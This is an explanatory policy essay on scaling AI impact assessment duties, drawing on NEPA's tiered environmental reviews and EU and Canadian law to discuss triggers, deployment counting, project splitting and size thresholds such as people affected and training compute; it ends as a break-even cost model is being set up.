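# Scaling AI impact assessment and disclosure duties to size and risk

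## How environmental law scales its assessments, and how the idea reached AI

An impact assessment is a written study of a proposed action's likely effects and of ways to reduce the harmful ones. The model for most later impact assessment laws is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. NEPA applies to actions that federal agencies carry out, fund or permit, from highways to small research grants. A full study of each would overwhelm the agencies, so a few large or risky projects get a long study, those whose effects are uncertain get a short one, and whole categories of routine action get none.

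Legislators now ask for similar studies of AI systems and face the same problem of scale. They have to sort deployments, each of which is one organisation's use of an AI system for one purpose. That organisation, the deployer, is often a different company from the developer, which built the system. Requiring a hundred-page study of every office tool would create an unmanageable amount of paperwork, but exempting everything cheap and easy to install would miss software that helps decide who gets a job.

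### From screening to decision under NEPA

When a company asks to build a solar farm on federal land, the federal agency reviewing the request begins with screening, a short check of which level of study the proposed action needs. Under NEPA's rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the agency does not have to write any study if the action is not final, if the agency has no discretion to weigh environmental factors, if a study would clearly conflict with another law, or if the action falls within a categorical exclusion. The Code defines a categorical exclusion as a category of actions that an agency has found "normally does not significantly affect" the environment.

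Categorical exclusions are the bottom tier and cover most actions. The agency finds once, from experience with similar actions, that a type of action normally has no significant environmental effect, and then applies that finding to each new case that fits. Extraordinary circumstances, such as a protected species living on the site, can take a particular case out of the exclusion.

If no exclusion fits the solar farm, the agency considers whether the project's effects would be significant. If it can reasonably foresee a significant effect, it must write an environmental impact statement (EIS), the top tier. If it foresees none, or cannot tell, it writes an environmental assessment (EA), a concise public document. The EA leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or to a determination that the project needs an EIS after all. Some findings of no significant impact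 are "mitigated", meaning they hold only because the applicant has promised safeguards, such as keeping the panels away from a nesting ground.

When an agency doesn't know whether a project's effects will be significant, the project goes to the middle tier, the environmental assessment (EA). The agency need not commission new research to settle the question unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. The EA is therefore a fairly cheap way to find out whether an expensive study is worthwhile.

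An EIS covers the project's effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, and any irreversible commitment of resources. Agencies have traditionally published a draft, taken comments and answered them in a final version. However, Zapatka and Landau (2026) report in *NEPA by the Numbers*, a study for the environmental non-profit Clean Air Task Force, that agencies have recently cut back their duties to take and act on public input. NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, so it may still approve a damaging project once it has properly studied the damage.

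The tiers differ greatly in effort. Zapatka and Landau say an exclusion takes days or weeks, while the statute allows one year for an EA and two for an EIS, or three if the action is extraordinarily complex. Since 2023 the law has also capped the main text at 75 pages for an EA and 150 for an EIS, with 300 for the most complex cases. Cost figures are older and less complete. The US Department of Energy paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million per EIS between 2003 and 2012, according to *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

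### How few projects get the full study

The best-known figures on the tiers are estimates by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. GAO reported them in 2014: about 95% of NEPA analyses are categorical exclusions, less than 5% are EAs and less than 1% are EISs. The figures for exclusions and EAs were informed guesses, because agencies did not routinely track either.

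Zapatka and Landau counted 31,508 energy reviews in a machine-readable collection of NEPA documents from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre. Exclusions made up 91% of them, leaving roughly 2,800 reviews in the two higher tiers. Exclusions accounted for 96% of the reviews at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land.

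The 91% probably understates the share for energy as a whole. The collection takes its EISs from a government-wide database, but its exclusions and EAs are nearly complete for only those two agencies, so it is missing far more small reviews than large ones. The new count also covers only energy, while the old estimate covered all federal business, so the gap between 95% and 91% is not evidence of a trend.

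Within energy, the level of study rises with size. Solar projects with more generating capacity more often went through the heavier tiers. A grant for research into farming under solar panels might need only an exclusion, while a 200-megawatt plant in the Nevada desert gets a much closer look. But many exclusions cover office business and research money and never lead to construction, so exclusions make up 91% of reviews but a much smaller share of environmental effects. Zapatka and Landau also stress that counting exclusions doesn't measure how many were correct. A project that an agency excluded but should have studied counts the same as the purchase of a photocopier.

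These proportions matter more to the design of an AI scheme than the contents of an EIS. NEPA is affordable because more than nine in ten actions never reach a written assessment. An AI scheme that required impact statements without similar exclusions would be much more expensive.

### The European method of two lists

The European Union mainly uses lists to decide which projects need an environmental impact assessment. Its directive on these assessments dates from 1985 (the current version is from 2011 and was amended in 2014) and covers public and private projects that need official consent. Annex I lists the projects that always require a full assessment, many of them defined by size, such as power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres, and pig farms with more than 3,000 places for fattening pigs. Annex II lists types of project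 that may need one, including wind farms, shopping centres and livestock farms too small for Annex I.

National authorities screen Annex II projects by examining each case, setting their own thresholds, or combining the two. The directive requires them to consider the project's characteristics, the sensitivity of its location and the kind of impact it could have.

Under NEPA, a US agency must judge whether a project's effects are significant whenever no exclusion applies. In Europe the legislature has already made that judgement for everything in Annex I, so a farmer planning 3,500 places can look up the answer without a lawyer. But fixed thresholds don't account for location. A pig farm just under the threshold beside a drinking-water reservoir may do more harm than a bigger one on an empty plain. The second list exists largely for this reason, and projects below an Annex I threshold are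 usually screened and only sometimes completely exempt.

### From environmental statements to algorithmic ones

Lawmakers copied NEPA's impact assessments many times before anyone applied them to algorithms. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, traces their spread to privacy, human rights, criminal sentencing and police surveillance in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Private companies have as much practice with impact assessments as governments do, because NEPA covers any private project that needs federal money or a federal permit.

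An early proposal for AI came from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, took the EIS as a model and wrote a procedure for public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems. Before committing itself to a system, the agency would:

1. publish its own definition of "automated decision system";
2. disclose the system's purpose, reach and timetable;
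3. assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects, and plan a response;
4. set out how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running.

The public could then comment, and could challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

Reisman and colleagues based their case for acting before purchase partly on what happened in New Orleans. The data company Palantir had given the city's police a predictive policing system for free, so the system bypassed normal procurement and the city council knew little about it. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues argued that an assessment would have brought out the objections earlier, and they wanted the duty to cover every system, however an agency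 acquired it. They also distinguished their proposal from the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The EU duty covers private companies as well as public bodies, but deployers need not publish the results, and outside researchers have no right to check them.

The 2018 proposal has no tiers. An agency whose software meets the definition must complete all four steps, and the only relief comes at renewal, when a system that has not changed much needs only a light update. The definition therefore determines whether a system gets the full assessment or none. Reisman and colleagues recognized the danger of defining systems too broadly, and gave the example of an official who types up meeting notes and runs the spell-checker, which should not trigger an assessment. Under NEPA, a categorical exclusion would exempt the spell-checker.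 Under the AI Now scheme, each agency has to write a definition narrow enough to exclude it but broad enough to cover the software that assigns children to schools.

Selbst wrote three years later, with private companies in mind. By then, proposals fell into roughly three groups: long, open-ended statements like NEPA's, European data protection assessments that a regulator may see but the public usually does not, and a scored questionnaire that Canada's government had introduced for its own departments. Selbst thinks impact assessments suit projects whose social effects are unknown and hard to measure, whose builders have the knowledge to estimate those effects but little incentive to do so, and whose effects the public has no other way to discover. He argues that AI meets all these conditions.

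The central difficulty in Selbst's article is that when only the company has the knowledge, the company must write the assessment, and it will do so with profit and legal liability in mind. He therefore separates two goals. The first is to make developers think about harm early enough to change the design, which he expects to work only in firms that already feel some social obligation. The second is to create a record of what the firm decided and why, which courts and legislators can use later. Selbst rests the case for assessments mainly on the second goal, because even grudging compliance produces some record. He acknowledges a serious objection, which is that reformers may get only one chance at legislation, and if they use it to require paperwork, they may never get the stronger rules that something like facial recognition might need.

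He argues from organisational theory and the history of other regulation, since there were hardly any AI assessments to measure in 2021. If he is right, that complicates borrowing from NEPA. A deployment in the bottom tier leaves little or no record. Environmental agencies could accept that because they had long experience of the actions they excluded. That experience is missing for AI, which is a large part of the reason for wanting assessments.

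### The duties in force in late 2026

The EU's AI Act also uses lists. One annex names high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and some deployers of such systems must write a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before first use. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. The same amendment lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to draw up a template questionnaire.

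A high-risk system put on the market before the new start date is covered by the rules only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and has no significant design changes could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely.

California is stricter about processing that is already under way. Its privacy regulator's rules require a risk assessment for several kinds of data processing, including the use of automated tools for significant decisions, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026). Businesses must assess new processing before it starts. If processing began before 2026 and continues, they have until the end of 2027 to assess it, according to Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm. They must also send the regulator a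 summary and an attestation by 1 April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026 with a narrower law. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the new law as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general has finished the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

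| Regime | Who must assess | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions, wholly or in part | In force, for systems developed or bought since April 2020 |
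| US federal agencies, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies that use "high-impact" AI | April 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy law whose data processing poses a significant risk | 1 January 2026 for new processing; 31 December 2027 for older processing |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Nobody; deployers owe notice, records and human review instead | 1 January 2027 |

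The EU row leaves out ordinary private employers. Their hiring software counts as high-risk, which triggers other duties, but they do not have to write the fundamental rights assessment.

### Four deployments, and where the comparison with dams and roads breaks down

Four hypothetical deployments illustrate the sorting problem. A 50-person firm lets its staff search the company's own documents with an AI tool. A large employer uses a hiring screen that ranks 30,000 applicants a year. A public agency uses a system that checks 200,000 benefit claimants and flags some for fraud investigation. An online shop has a chatbot with 5 million users. The chatbot reaches 25 times as many people as the fraud system, but a wrong fraud flag may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, which is worse than the refund a customer may lose because of a wrong chatbot answer.

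Environmental law has dealt for half a century with large projects that have mild effects and small projects that are dangerous. That experience applies to AI, but other parts of the comparison between environmental law and AI regulation are weaker.

People who live along the route of a planned road can see the survey stakes, attend the hearing and sue. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that courts have given environmental assessment much of its force through such lawsuits, by setting a minimum standard of care. By contrast, the applicants the hiring screen ranks lowest live in different towns and do not know one another. Most will never learn that software ranked them, let alone that it ranked people like them badly. US courts often fail to recognise such harms, and when they do recognise them, they look for an injury to one identifiable person.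 Metcalf and colleagues cite Robert Williams, who sued the Detroit police in 2021 after a false arrest involving facial recognition. He could sue because the police had arrested him, but people at risk of the same error had no legal way to demand that the police stop using a system trained on biased data.

The contrast is one of degree, since people downwind of a chimney may not know what they are breathing either. But a monitor on the chimney can measure the emissions, whereas the employer and the developer hold the evidence about a hiring screen. A company that could be liable for dangers it knows about also has a reason not to look for them. Even an honest assessor would have trouble measuring an unfair ranking, because it has no agreed unit comparable to tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Metcalf et al. (2021) warn that the "impacts" in an assessment can diverge from the harms that people actually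 suffer.

Deployments also change after launch. A dam still largely matches its impact statement after ten years, but the developer of the shop's chatbot may replace the underlying model several times a year, and the shop may decide to let the chatbot approve refunds. An assessment that was accurate at launch can be wrong within months. The AI Now proposal addressed this by having assessments renewed every two years. California's rules are tighter. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change that adds to the risk or weakens a safeguard, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026).

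AI deployments also far outnumber federal environmental reviews. The collection behind the energy count holds about 60,000 federal reviews of every kind, most of them from a period of some 25 years. Far more firms than that are the size of the one with the document search, and each can start several deployments in a week. NEPA reduces repetition through the programmatic review, in which an agency studies a whole programme once and bases shorter "tiered" reviews on it. In the energy data, a tiered EIS took a median of 593 days, against 1,087 for a standard one, though Zapatka and Landau had few cases and left out the time agencies spent on the programmatic review itself. A single study of a widely sold hiring product, with a short supplement from each employer, would work the same way. US agencies have seldom used this approach even where it fits. Only 161 of 1,326 EAs and EISs for low-carbon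 energy were programmatic or tiered.

Finally, the solar company had to apply for permission, so the agency learned about the project and could require a study at that point. The 50-person firm doesn't need approval to turn on its document search, and in most places the employer with 30,000 applicants doesn't need approval to use its system either.

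## Deciding what sets off the duty and what counts as one deployment

Because most AI deployments need no permit, deployers must work out for themselves whether they owe an assessment. The law therefore needs a trigger (the condition that brings an action under the scheme) that deployers can recognise in their own plans. Even a good assessment procedure has no effect on projects that never enter it. In *Project Impact Assessments*, a chapter on Canadian federal law, Hazell considers the rules on triggering and coverage arguably as important as those for the assessment itself.

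### Everything unless excluded, or only what is listed

Canada's federal environmental law has used both main approaches. Under a 1992 act, in force from 1995, any project that involved a physical structure and fell partly under federal jurisdiction needed an assessment unless a law or regulation excluded it. Hazell calls this "all in unless excluded". The exclusions covered emergencies, national security and projects with insignificant environmental effects. The current act, from 2019, instead uses a regulation called the Project List, which names the types of project that need an impact assessment and sets thresholds for them.

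The older approach wastes screenings, because officials have to look at every minor job until somebody writes an exclusion for it. A list saves that work but misses harmful projects that fall just below a threshold or are of a type nobody thought to include. These projects are also harder to discover than pointless screenings, because the agency has no files on them to count. For unlisted projects, outsiders can only examine the government's reasons for its list, and Hazell criticises the lack of transparency about how Canada's government chose the entries.

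The same trade-off applies to AI. Suppose the 50-person firm with the document search starts three AI deployments a week. Screening each for half an hour would take 78 hours a year, about two working weeks, and would probably turn up nothing. A list of covered uses spares the firm that work. Colorado's 2026 law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, lists seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. But it defines housing as the lease or purchase of a home, so the law probably doesn't cover a landlord who uses AI to decide whose repairs come first.

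Canada's government applies a much broader test to its own software. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the directive covers any automation of an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It excludes pure research but covers a pilot as soon as the output contributes to decisions about real clients. Such a broad test is manageable because the directive applies to only about 97 institutions, which can ask a central office for advice. For a law that covers every business in a state, a list of covered uses is more practical. Ideally, the law would also have a second list of neighbouring uses that need only a short check, following the model of Europe's environmental directive.

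Both the Colorado and the Canadian triggers depend on a decision about a person, but a chatbot can do harm without making one. Colorado has a separate act for conversational AI, which requires operators to protect users and report to the attorney general every year, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). A scheme triggered only by decisions would miss most of what the online shop's chatbot does with its 5 million users.

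### How far the output drives the decision

A list of sensitive areas is too broad by itself, because it would cover even the calendar software an employer uses to schedule job interviews. Legislators therefore add a test of how much the software's output influences the decision.

Canada's broad test covers any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even when an official has the final word. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's examples include CV-screening tools and software that summarises a client's file for the deciding official. Software that only applies a rule fixed by law, such as a minimum age of 18, is out of scope because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement. Colorado, by contrast, exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. That exemption keeps a lot of harmless office software out of scope, but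 a summary that omits a doctor's letter can get a claim rejected, just as a low score can.

Colorado's new law applies when an output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The state's 2024 act, which never took effect, used "substantial factor" instead, according to the vendor GLACIS (2026). The new law requires no impact assessments, but its wording would work equally well to trigger them.

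The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules brought back much of the test that the legislature had just replaced. In August 2026 the department proposed two readings of "*de minimis*". The narrow one covered only factors with a trifling or incidental effect, while the broad one covered any factor that was not "a substantial factor". Suppose an employer gives a candidate's AI score a weight of 15% and bases the rest on an interview and a work sample. The score is clearly more than trifling, so the law applies under the narrow reading. Under the broad one, the employer could argue that the other factors mattered much more and that the law doesn't apply. The October draft took the broad reading, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce.

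However, the rules also shift the burden of proof to the employer. The attorney general adopted them on 19 November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes their hiring example. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. Because the manager saw the score, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. An employer whose manager simply hires the top name on the list cannot rebut it. The rules are not yet final, and a court has suspended enforcement of the law until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

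Crenshaw objects that the October draft treated correlation as causation because it presumed influence whenever the reviewer had seen the output and the decision agreed with it. The presumption would apply even to a recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool. He is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. But only the employer knows what the recruiter read and for how long, so without a presumption an applicant would have almost no way to prove influence. The adopted version, as Staney quotes it, seems to rely less on agreement. It treats a decision that went against the score as one piece of evidence in the employer's favor.

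California's test is the narrowest of the three. Its rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They don't cover a business if a person understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. New York City's hiring law has a similarly narrow test.

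The table applies all three tests to the employer that ranks 30,000 applicants a year, as if each test covered private employers everywhere.

| Test | Recruiters study every application and also see its score | Recruiters open only the 1,000 top-ranked applications |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: supports a decision at any point | In scope | In scope |
| Colorado: materially influences a decision | Presumed in scope, but the employer can rebut this | In scope for the 29,000 that nobody opened |
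| California: substantially replaces human decision-making | Out of scope if the recruiters understand the scores and can overrule them | In scope for the 29,000 that nobody opened |

Few employers fit the middle column. Reading all 30,000 applications at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which is more than one person's working year, and employers buy ranking software to avoid that work.

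Canada's test has a practical advantage for impact assessments, which come before the first decision. Colorado's test relies on evidence of the time and reasoning recruiters put into reviewing the ranking, which exists only afterwards and can differ from one applicant to the next. A deployer can apply Canada's test from the design alone, by checking whether anyone who decides will see the output or receive a list that the software has filtered. The degree of influence can then help determine how thorough the assessment should be.

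### Model, system, deployer or use

After deciding which actions are in scope, a legislator has to decide what counts as one deployment. Suppose one developer's language model powers four hiring products, each with 100 employers as customers. All 400 employers use the model to rank applicants, and 100 of them also use it to choose staff for promotion.

| What counts as one | Number of assessments | Main weakness |
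|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | The developer doesn't know the jobs, the applicants or the cut-off scores |
| System (the hiring product) | 4 | The vendor doesn't know what each employer does with the ranking |
| Deployer | 400 | One study mixes hiring with promotion |
| Deployment (one deployer's use for one purpose) | 500 | Most of the text about the product is the same in every study |

The deployment is the best unit for the duty, because people gain or lose a job through one employer's use of a product for one purpose. To avoid repeating work, vendors can study each product once and a shorter supplement can cover each deployment, as in NEPA's programmatic reviews. Suppose a full assessment takes 100 hours, 70 of them spent on the product. Assessing 500 deployments separately would take 50,000 hours. If those deployments used four products, four vendor studies and 500 supplements of 30 hours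 each would take 15,280 hours.

The vendor of the hiring product is better placed to write the shared study than the developer of the underlying model. Colorado's law already requires developers, a term that includes vendors of covered products, to give deployers a description of intended uses, training data and known limitations. But a company that makes a component is not a "developer" under the law if somebody builds it into a decision tool without the company's actual knowledge. The maker of a general-purpose model may therefore have nothing to disclose about hiring, while the vendor that advertises the product to recruiters clearly does.

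Outsourcing makes deployments harder to count. The Colorado Department of Law notes that the law does not explicitly cover deployers that rely on a tool run by someone else, and it asked for comments on a staffing agency that runs the tool for an employer. An agency with 400 clients might write one assessment if it counts as the deployer, but 400 would be needed if each employer does. If the law placed the duty on the employer, which makes the final decision, and required the agency to supply the facts, employers could not shed the duty by hiring a contractor.

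### When an update becomes a new action

Counting every model update as a new deployment would turn those 500 assessments into 6,000 a year if the models were updated monthly. But if no update counted, an assessment could describe software that is no longer in use.

Canada's directive requires a new assessment if a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities or functioning, changes the population the system affects, or uses it for a related or different service. Routine maintenance, security patches, a move to another server and retraining that doesn't significantly affect the system's functioning do not require one. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt from the directive until a department significantly modifies them.

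Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Deployers that owe a fundamental rights impact assessment have a separate duty to update it when it is out of date.

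The two tests can give different answers. If an employer uses a product to rank warehouse applicants and then starts ranking nurses with it, Canada's test requires a new assessment because the affected population has changed. Under the EU definition, the intended purpose, ranking job applicants, may well be the same. The EU definition also favours developers that plan their changes in advance, which is sensible for software that changes constantly. But a developer could describe future changes so broadly that few of them count as unplanned.

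Deployers can apply either test only if they know the software has changed. Colorado's law therefore requires developers to notify deployers of any "material update", meaning one likely to affect the product's outputs or performance in a way that matters for its intended use. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer about them directly.

Words like "significantly" and "material" still leave a lot to judgement, but an employer can measure the effect of an update by running the old and new versions on the same past applications. If 2% of the 30,000 applicants switch between rejection and interview, the update would have changed the result for 600 people. The employer should compare each new version with the one it last assessed, because twelve updates that are each too minor to count can add up to a very different ranking.

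### Splitting one project into several

Project splitting, or "salami-slicing", means dividing one project into parts so that each avoids the assessment the whole would need. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, examined literature, legislation, case law and practice, mainly in Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. This kind of evidence is better for showing how splitting happens than how often it happens. Regulators have focused on developers who split a project to avoid assessment altogether, but the study found several other methods and motives.

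His remedies include explicit bans on splitting projects, more involvement by the authority that approves the project, and stronger assessment of whole plans and programmes. He would also make scoping, the early decision on what a study must cover, compulsory, and would stop developers from leaving parts of a project out of the study. He also recommends judging projects case by case instead of by thresholds. That would remove the main incentive to split projects and the incentive for bunching, where firms stay just below a threshold. But it would take a lot of work for AI, since someone would have to examine each of a very large number of deployments. An AI scheme will probably have to keep its thresholds and rely on a rule about which deployments to add together.

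Spain's Supreme Court ruled in March 2025 that sharing infrastructure does not by itself make separate wind farms one project. The energy company Greenalia had planned three neighbouring wind farms in Galicia, called Campelo, Bustelo and Monte Toural, with shared connections to the grid. The regional high court annulled the permits for Campelo and Bustelo, partly because it regarded the three farms as a single project that needed a joint assessment. The Supreme Court overturned the Campelo decision. It reasoned that Spanish regulations encourage wind farms to share infrastructure because this limits environmental damage, and that courts have to look at the circumstances of each case. Watson Farley & Williams, a law firm that represented Greenalia, quotes this reasoning in *Supreme Court confirms processing of Campelo Wind Farm by Xunta de Galicia* (2025).

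The court applied the same reasoning to Bustelo in May 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *The Supreme Court establishes case law on the environmental assessment* (2026), the decisive question is whether separate handling caused a "real dilution of environmental control". It had not, because each farm had gone through the most rigorous type of assessment, which included a study of the three farms' combined effects. Developers could not use this reasoning to defend three farms that had each escaped a full study by being small. The rulings also barely address the quality of the combined study. In the Campelo case, the Supreme Court criticised the regional court for never examining whether that study was sufficient.

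According to Watson Farley & Williams, the regional court's simpler rule stopped work on Campelo for more than a year, although the farm had already undergone a full assessment.

### A counting rule for AI deployments

The 400 employers in the example do not become one deployer by using the same model, just as three wind farms do not become one by sharing a grid connection. But treating deployments separately can weaken control of AI in two ways. An employer may split its use into parts small enough for a lower tier, or each assessment may be complete without anyone examining the combined effect. If one model ranks applicants for all 400 employers, an applicant it wrongly ranks low may be rejected by all of them, and no single employer's assessment would show this.

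These considerations lead to the following rule:

1. Within one organisation, including its subsidiaries and contractors, uses that share a model, a purpose and a population count as one deployment, and the organisation adds up the people affected.
2. Uses by unrelated organisations remain separate deployments, but the vendor's shared study must cover their combined effect.
3. Uses that differ in model, purpose or population are separate unless separate handling would put a part in a lower tier than the whole or leave a combined effect unstudied.

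Suppose full assessment starts at 10,000 people a year. An employer that spreads its 30,000 applicants evenly over ten subsidiaries would have 3,000 in each, and could avoid full assessment if each subsidiary were counted separately. The rule prevents this by counting them together. A hospital that uses one model to rank job applicants and to flag patients at risk of a fall has two deployments, because both the purpose and the people are different.

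An employer could try to split one deployment along any of the three terms, so their definitions matter. "Purpose" should mean the decision that a person faces, such as getting a job or not, so that "scoring" and "shortlisting" do not count as two purposes. "Population" should include everyone who faces that decision, whichever office handles the application. Slightly customised versions of a model should count as the same model. An employer could still buy three unrelated products and give each a third of its applicants. The third part of the rule covers that case, but a regulator would have to notice the split first.

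## Choosing a measure of size and where to draw the line

An employer that ranks 30,000 applicants a year would owe a full assessment under a threshold of 10,000 people and nothing under a threshold of 100,000. A legislator has to decide what to count before choosing a threshold. Laws on AI and online platforms already measure size by users, revenue, staff and the computing power used to train a model. These measures would rank the four hypothetical deployments very differently, and one measure could put the 50-person firm's document search first.

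### People, users, revenue and staff

The best measure of a deployment's size is the number of people it affects in a year, meaning everyone the software helps to judge or who relies on its answers. This can be very different from the number of users. The hiring screen may have a dozen users, all recruiters, but its errors can affect any of 30,000 applicants. The two numbers are the same for the online shop's chatbot, because its 5 million users are the people a wrong answer can hurt.

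A regulator can't tell how many people a hiring screen affects without the employer's records. Most employers record who applied, and last year's total gives a reasonable forecast for a system that hasn't started yet. The main weakness of this measure is that "affected" can be defined in different ways. If the benefits agency's system checks 200,000 claimants and flags 4,000, the agency could argue that it affects only the 4,000, so the law has to specify which group counts.

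Revenue and staff numbers are easier to check because firms already report them, but they describe the organisation, not the deployment. A vendor with 40 employees may sell a hiring product to 100 employers. If each has 30,000 applicants a year, the product ranks 3 million people a year. The benefits agency has no sales revenue at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, concludes that generic thresholds based on the developer seem undesirable at present.

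A decent argument for still counting revenue or staff is that they indicate what a firm can afford. A $40,000 assessment costs 2% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million, but less than 0.01% for one that takes in $500 million. However, a wrongly rejected applicant loses just as much when the employer is small. Templates and shared vendor studies would lower the cost for small firms without leaving their applicants unprotected.

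The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI gives "small mid-caps", companies just above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized firms, some of the relief that smaller firms already had under the AI Act. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and face a lower cap on fines. A small developer's recruitment tool still counts as high-risk, and the developer must provide the same level of protection as a larger one.

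The small mid-cap category also shows how hard it is to remove a cliff. Under general EU rules, a firm that grew past 250 employees lost its relief all at once. According to Portugal Global's *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies*, the European Commission created the new category of nearly 38,000 companies because this "cliff-edge" could discourage growth. The Council of the EU summarises the Commission's definition as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. There is now a second, smaller cliff at 750 employees. In June 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to move it to 1,000 in a separate package of laws, according to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)*.

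### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common threshold in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives three reasons for its popularity. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. Because developers can estimate it early, it suits a duty that has to begin before the action it covers.

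The same report finds that compute is a poor predictor of risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or how people use it. Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The report recommends using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that may need a closer look.

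Compute can rank deployments in the wrong order of risk. The 50-person firm's document search may run on one of the largest models available, while the hiring screen may be a small statistical model trained on a laptop. A compute threshold would then require an assessment of the document search and exempt the hiring screen.

Developers can also get around a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI models while they run, lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using much more computing power than usual when the model answers questions. The last method works because every regime in the paper's table counts only training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes also have no independent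 technical way to check the figures that developers report.

| Measure | Link to harm | Source for checking it | Easy way to stay under the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Close, if the law also considers the harm per person | Deployer's records | Count only some of the people |
| Users | Close for chatbots, poor for decisions about other people | Deployer's logs | Leave out visitors without an account |
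| Revenue | Weak, and meaningless for public agencies | Audited accounts | Run the system through a small affiliate |
| Staff | Weak | Payroll and tax records | Use contractors |
| Training compute | Weak for deployments | Developer's own report | Build on an existing model |

### The thresholds legislators have chosen

| Law | Line | Who is bound | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Developers | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it and report serious incidents |
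| EU AI Act, relief for smaller firms | Small and medium-sized firms have fewer than 250 staff; small mid-caps have fewer than 750; financial limits also apply | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Simpler documents and lower caps on fines below the line |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Online platforms and search engines | Yearly assessment of systemic risks and an independent audit |
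| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers | Published safety framework for the larger firms |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Developers | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

An employer or a benefits agency can't use any of these thresholds to decide whether to assess its own deployment. The compute and revenue thresholds in California and New York cover a handful of companies that train the largest models, and are meant to address catastrophic risks from the models themselves. The Digital Services Act comes closest to measuring reach, but its threshold is so high that even the shop's chatbot, with 5 million users, has only a ninth of the users required.

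California's combination of thresholds is still a useful design. Compute is the first filter, much as the experts had recommended a few months earlier, and revenue then determines which companies owe the heavier duties. A law on deployments could similarly filter by type of use, then assign the heavier duties by the number of people affected.

### A break-even size

An assessment is worth its cost if it prevents at least that much harm. To find how large a deployment must be for this to hold, suppose it affects N people and an assessment costs C. Let p be the chance that the deployment has a serious defect, h the average harm per person if it does, and e the share of that harm the assessment prevents.

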